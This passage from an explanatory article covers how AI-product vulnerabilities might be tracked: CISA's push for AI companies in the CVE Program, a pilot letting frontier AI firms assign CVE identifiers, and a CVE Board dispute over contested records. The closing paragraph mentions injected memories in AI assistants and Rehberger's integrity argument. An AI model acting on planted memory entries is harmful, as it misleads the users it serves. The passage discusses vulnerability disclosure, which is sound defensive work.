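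A common system also wouldn't end disagreements about responsibility. The US government seems to want AI companies to take a larger part in the existing one, the CVE Program. In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that funds the programme, said AI companies "should be better represented" (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial that would let leading AI companies assign CVE identifiers as researchers. Most of the trial's conditions concern flaws that the companies' AI systems find in other suppliers' software, so it may add few records about their own assistants.

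CVE Board members disagreed in October 2025 about how to handle disputed records. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision. Others thought it more valuable to show both sides in the record and let readers decide how to respond. The second approach would work reasonably well for injected memories. A record could include both Rehberger's argument about integrity and the vendor's reasons for calling the problem a safety issue, if the vendor was willing to give them.
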